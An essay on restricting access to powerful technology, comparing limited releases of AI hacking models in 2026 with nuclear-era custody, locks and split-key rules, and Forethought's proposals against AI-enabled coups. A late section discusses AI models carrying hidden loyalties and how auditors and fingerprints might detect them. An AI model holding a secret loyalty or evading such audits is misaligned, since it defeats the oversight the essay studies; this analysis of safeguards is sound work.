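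Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* puts its ExploitBench score at 54.4 per cent, compared with 78.0 per cent for Mythos 5. The Straits Times reported that, in a test by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos. In Irregular's simulations of longer attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate, slightly different assessment.

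Open models therefore took about two months to match Mythos at finding weaknesses and almost five to come close at turning them into attacks. In October they were still well behind the leading models at long attacks on whole networks. The leading models kept improving, so the few still have the best ones, but everyone else gets roughly what the few had several months earlier. If a model ever becomes good enough to help one person kill millions, having a better model will not make that one safe, and a similar lag would give the rest of society only months to prepare.

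### Prudence or control by an elite?

Supporters of the restrictions argue that even a few months of restricted access are useful. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Confirming each flaw, writing a repair and getting users to install it now takes longer than finding the flaw. Releasing the model's weights would have given attackers the same tool during that work, and Anthropic could not have taken it back. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained it.

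The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought such fears were exaggerated. In early October he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open model in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month without causing a catastrophe. A wave of serious security flaws followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He still thinks causing harm takes more than finding a flaw. For example, the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from visitors who used Firefox, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit it.

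Lambert's evidence counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it doesn't show that the restriction was unnecessary. By the time GLM-5.3 was available, defenders had been using Mythos Preview to repair software for more than four months. A leak in April would have reached attackers before defenders made those repairs.

Restrictions also keep good tools from defenders. Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. In June it had about 200 partners, roughly one in a thousand of that number. OpenAI argued that government approval of users should not become the long-term default because it denies the best models to security teams and foreign partners. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open models to help it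 win a three-month contest to find weaknesses in real networks.

Others object to the power itself. A private company decided which banks and power suppliers could protect themselves first, though no voter or court had given it that task. The government's order had more legal authority but came with hardly any more explanation. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with clear and fair procedures. Buterin's warning about second- and third-class citizens applies to both the company and the government, since each divided users into those it trusted and those it did not.

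A company might also restrict a model for profit and call it safety. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a developer with a narrow lead might gain most by keeping its best model to itself and using it to build products that competitors cannot match. Altman rejected the idea for OpenAI and called concentrated power over AI "a terrifying thing". Anthropic chose Google, a direct competitor, as one of its partners, which is some evidence against a commercial motive. It has also since cut the price for approved users from $25 to $8 per million units of input text. A company could still keep a later model to itself.

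### What can eight months show?

The restrictions of 2026 show that a developer or a government can cut off access to a model within hours while its weights remain private. They are much weaker evidence of how long such control can last. The limits on GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 lasted 13 and 19 days, but they ended because the government lifted them, so those periods reflect how long officials took to decide rather than how long a monopoly could survive. Anthropic's limits on Mythos have lasted longer, but partly because the company can keep replacing the model with a better one.

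The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence too. If a technology had a 50 per cent chance of causing one each year, there would still be a 63 per cent chance of none in eight months. These months also provide no evidence about whether AI would let a ruler do without people, because no army has replaced its soldiers with machines.

The evidence is strongest on the limits of national control. The US government could switch off Fable 5 worldwide but could not stop Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.2 the same week. A restriction meant to last for years would need at least the American and Chinese governments to enforce it together.

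## Can the few be made answerable without arming everyone?

A society could leave a dangerous technology with a few people and still prevent any of them from using it alone. It could divide control among them, or give outsiders the power to inspect and overrule them. Governments have tried or seriously proposed several such arrangements, mostly for nuclear weapons. One objection is that no such compromise can last.

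### The ruler that buckles

Rosco Hunter's essay *The Buckling World Hypothesis* compares a society to a plastic ruler held between two hands. Under gentle pressure, the ruler springs back straight after a nudge. Once the pressure passes a critical level, even a slight nudge makes the ruler bow up or down, and it stays bent. The pressure represents technological progress, and the bend represents a change in state power, which Hunter defines as the state's capacity to prevent and limit threats to its security.

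With modest technology, a state that becomes too strong provokes revolts it cannot foresee, and citizens lack the means to keep a state weak for long. The state's power therefore returns to a moderate level. With advanced technology, individuals can threaten the state at any time. The state either takes total control, and can then predict and stop resistance, or collapses into an anarchy that is hard to escape because dangerous weapons are widespread.

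Mathematicians call this pattern a pitchfork bifurcation. Its simplest equation is:

rate of change of x = ax − x³

Here x is the distance of state power from its moderate level, and a is the distance of technology above the threshold. If a is negative, x returns to zero. If a is positive, x moves away from zero and settles at √a (more control) or −√a (less). Just above the threshold √a is small, so this equation predicts only a small change in state power at first, well short of absolute tyranny or anarchy.

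The analogy would count as evidence if somebody measured technology and state power separately, named the threshold in advance, and found that countries beyond it moved away from the middle. Hunter does none of this, and the essay's stated aim is to picture a vulnerable world, whether or not we live in one. Its main example is the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which included mass surveillance. But in 2015 Congress partly reversed that response by ending the bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

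The ruler in the example is also unbraced. A strut braced at its midpoint can bear four times the load before it buckles. Courts and legislatures might brace a state in a similar way, and Hunter accepts that a civilisation, unlike a ruler, can resist the forces on it. The diagram also has only one scale for state power, but a government can be strong enough to stop anyone else from building a bomb while its own leader needs other people's consent to use one.

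### An owner above all nations

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the American government asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, chaired the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) rejected the obvious plan of banning the bomb and sending inspectors.

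Making fuel for power stations and making explosives for bombs involve much of the same work. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and know as much as the operators. The consultants doubted that able scientists would want such a dreary job. They also thought countries would suspect each other of cheating, which would give them a reason to cheat.

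The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research. Inspectors would no longer have to judge what a plant was for, because any dangerous plant run by a country would break the rules. The plan was possible because bombs required uranium. The report noted that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy came from clay or iron, a situation close to Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment.

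The authority would need a supervisor. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* suggests that a United Nations body could oversee it much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. No guard force could defend a plant against the country around it, so the authority would spread its plants among several countries. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would still have plants on theirs, and they would have at least a year to respond before the first country had enough bombs to affect a war. This safeguard is uncomfortable because it puts several countries close to being able to build bombs and relies on each to react if another seizes its plants.

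President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech of 14 June, added swift punishment for violators and barred any country from vetoing it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb before controls were in place, destroying existing bombs within three months and keeping the veto. The UN's atomic commission adopted the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council.

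*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) argues that the Baruch Plan had more than enough reasons to fail. One was that the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources early, while the United States kept its bombs and could still walk away. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that his government wanted to see the Soviets' only two cards before deciding whether to play. Another was that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb.

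Neither side wanted a deal very much. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The long argument over the veto probably mattered little because, as critics said at the time, if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the voting rules were.

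International ownership has never had a real test. The 1946 attempt to establish it failed because the United States would not give up its nuclear lead first and the Soviet Union would not stop trying to catch up. Zaidi and Dafoe think a deal might have been easier if the two countries had been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces.

### Who kept the bombs?

Congress tried something similar at home with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave custody of all American nuclear weapons to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The armed forces still had the bombers needed to deliver them. Engineers soon developed bombs with removable cores, so the commission could let the military have a casing without giving it a usable weapon.

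Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, traces how this arrangement came apart in small steps.

| Year | What the military gained |
|---|---|
| 1950 | 90 bombs without cores, for training |
| 1951 | A few complete weapons for Guam, which Truman approved without first consulting the commission |
| 1952 | Responsibility for all bombs kept abroad |
| 1953 | Cores for the casings it already had |
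| 1956 | Some of the most powerful weapons, and automatic transfer of the rest in an emergency |
| 1959 | Full control of all weapons at dispersed sites |

In early 1953 the United States had about 1,000 nuclear weapons, and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held all but a few dozen. By 1961 the country had about 18,000, and the military held 90 per cent. The commission still held about 1,800, more than it had in 1953, but this no longer restrained anyone because the armed forces had some 16,000 of their own.

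An agreement between the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense, in force from July 1956, let certain commanders start the transfer themselves by declaring a defence emergency. They had to tell the president immediately but did not need his permission first, which shows how far control had moved.

Wellerstein gives three connected reasons for the change. The Soviet bomb made speed seem more important. Lilienthal, the commission's first chairman, fought hard for civilian custody, but later commissioners fought less. Newer weapons had sealed cores, which made separate custody impractical. Wellerstein places only limited blame on the technology, since engineers could have kept the cores removable if civilian custody had been the priority.

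The law let the president order transfers whenever he thought national defence required them, so he could empty the commission's stores without asking Congress to change the law. Most of the decisions were secret, so voters had no chance to object to them.

### Locks on the weapons

In 1960 members of Congress toured bases in Europe and found American bombs on allied aircraft, in one case guarded by a single American sentry. After reading their report, President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies while experts looked for a solution. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records his decision to fit electronic locks to all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those meant for American forces.

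These locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code. Soldiers can then have the weapon while their superiors keep the code, which restores some of the separation that disappeared with removable cores. An early paper in *NSAM 160* lists four possible aims, from easiest to hardest:

1. Stop a single mentally disturbed person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirement of American control.
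3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seizes it.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had resisted the locks meant to prevent unauthorized use because they might also delay an authorized launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that until 1977 the air force set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would slow a launch. The air force has denied this. If Blair was right, the installed locks gave no effective protection for years, and nobody outside the air force could tell.

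The fourth aim was nearly tested in July 2016. During a failed coup in Turkey, the government cut off power to Incirlik air base, where the United States is widely believed to keep nuclear bombs, and arrested the base's Turkish commander as a plotter. The episode shows why a lock on such weapons is worth having, but it didn't test one, because nobody tried to take the bombs.

### The arithmetic of split keys

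A second safeguard is to require more than one person. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

Suppose each keyholder has a 0.01 chance of being willing to misuse the weapon in a given year, and a 0.05 chance of being unavailable when a proper order arrives. If both of two keys are necessary, the chance of misuse is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. But the weapon fails whenever either person is missing, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975. If any two of three keys are enough, the probabilities are:

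- Misuse: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003
- Failure to act: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.007

| Keys needed | Chance of misuse | Chance of failing to act |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Two of two | 0.0001 | 0.0975 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.007 |
| Three of five | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

Adding a spare keyholder makes the two-key rule far more reliable and only slightly raises the risk of misuse. Two arsenals under the two-of-three rule would have a combined risk of about 6 in 10,000 a year, just under Sotos's limit for keeping the median time to first use at a thousand years. With a single key for each arsenal, the combined risk would be about 200 in 10,000.

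All of this assumes that the keyholders decide independently. Suppose instead that anyone who turns rogue has a one-in-ten chance of persuading each colleague to join. The chance of misuse rises about twentyfold under both rules, to 0.002 for two of two and 0.006 for two of three. Misuse is almost three times as likely under the two-of-three rule because a rogue has two colleagues to approach.

Multiple keys protect even less when the keyholders share a commander. Suppose the commander has a 0.01 chance of giving a disastrous order, and each of three keyholders would refuse it one time in five. At least two would still obey about 90 per cent of the time, so the chance of misuse is about 0.009, hardly lower than with one key. A false alarm that appears on everyone's screen could have the same effect even if nobody intends harm.

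The American president controls the country's nuclear weapons under an arrangement that Truman established, according to the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020). Launch officers check that an order is genuine but do not judge whether it is wise. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) describes how the military estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything necessary to carry it out, a measure under which a crew's refusal counts as a system failure.

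In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The air force removed him from the course and later discharged him. The following year, as Richard Nixon's presidency was collapsing, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on an unusual order from the White House, though no law gave him a veto. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a report on launch authority, has a chapter on the fragility of norms, and Schlesinger's precaution was weaker than a norm because it depended on one official's courage.

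Keyholders with different superiors and different sources of information would be closer to the independence the calculation requires. A president, a legislator and a judge, for example, would be harder for one person to command or deceive. They would also take longer to decide, which is a serious drawback for missiles that must launch within minutes but a much smaller one for almost anything else.

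### Splitting control of AI

To prevent coups carried out with AI, Forethought similarly proposes that no single person should command enough military AI to stage one. Junior officers could each direct a small group of machines, so that a general would still need human subordinates. Alternatively, commanding a large force could require approval from several officials, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Human soldiers would then have to deal with any uprising, and could still refuse.

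It also recommends that armies buy from several suppliers that do not all use the same company's AI to design their products. Otherwise the suppliers would be no more independent than keyholders who all obey one commander.

Independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties by examining a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the code and records from its development. Different human teams would control different stages of the work, and security would have to protect against the company's own senior executives. Developers could also store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places. Checking the model against these stored fingerprints would reveal later tampering, but not whether the model was sound to begin with.

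The value of several audits depends on how independent they are. If each had a 50 per cent chance of finding a hidden loyalty in an AI, three independent audits would all miss it 12.5 per cent of the time. If all three relied on the same flawed tool, they could do no better than one. Forethought's worst case is a single national project far ahead of everyone else, where the only AI good enough to run the audit might itself be disloyal.

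Its plan for sharing access varies with the capability:

- **Hacking:** first the people who protect critical systems, then a wider group.
- **AI research:** a developer's employees and its auditors, so that leaders cannot create loyalties that nobody else understands.
- **Strategic advice:** the public where possible, or at least people from every political party.
- **Weapons design:** a restricted group, under the supervision of several government bodies.

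Letting a limited group of partners use a system is a sensible way to avoid both a monopoly and unrestricted access, but it doesn't by itself give those partners a say in how others use the system. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos, for example, but had no power over what the company did with the model.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It replies that a government cannot unilaterally rewrite a contract with an AI company, that other powerful people would defend checks that protect them, and that many leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. The last reply is the most convincing, because a safeguard that could not withstand a determined attack can still prevent an easy opportunity. The first reply is weaker than it looks. Two presidents dismantled civilian custody of nuclear weapons by using an exception in the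 act of Congress that protected it, and in June 2026 a single government order was enough to make Anthropic switch off two models.

### Which checks have held?

| Device | Record so far | What it still requires |
|---|---|---|
| International ownership | Never adopted | Rival states willing to give up the technology in step |
| Civilian custody | Largely gone by 1961 | Narrow legal exceptions, and a public that hears of transfers in time to object |
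| Locks and two-person rules | No known unauthorised nuclear explosion | Outsiders who can confirm that the locks and codes are really in use |
| Limits on the leader who gives the order | Mostly informal | A law requiring a second person's consent, and courts that protect officers who refuse |
| Audits and shared access for AI | Untested against a leader trying to seize power | A legal right of entry for auditors, and rival developers able to check each other's work |

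Locks and two-person rules have the best record, although luck may account for part of it. They also suit leaders, because they stop a sergeant or a thief without limiting the president's power. Civilian custody inconvenienced the generals, and presidents gave it up when they wanted weapons ready sooner. A check on the leader needs support from someone who does not work for the leader, just as Kennedy's locks had support from Congress. The tour of 1960 also counts against Hunter's picture, because control tightened again after slipping for a decade.

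Outside supervision can work only if there is time for it. Letting citizens watch those who control the weapons, as David Brin proposes, might expose a secret transfer, but neither citizens nor courts could stop a launch that takes minutes. Rival states can help by agreeing to keep fewer missiles ready to fire, though under the Non-Proliferation Treaty they have only promised to negotiate about disarmament.

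A decision to strike first is seldom as urgent as a decision to retaliate. Since 2016, members of Congress have introduced bills that would bar a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The bills would still let the president respond at once to a nuclear attack. None of the versions introduced up to 2023 became law. Such a law would still depend on officers recognising and refusing an illegal order, so they would need better protection than Major Hering had.
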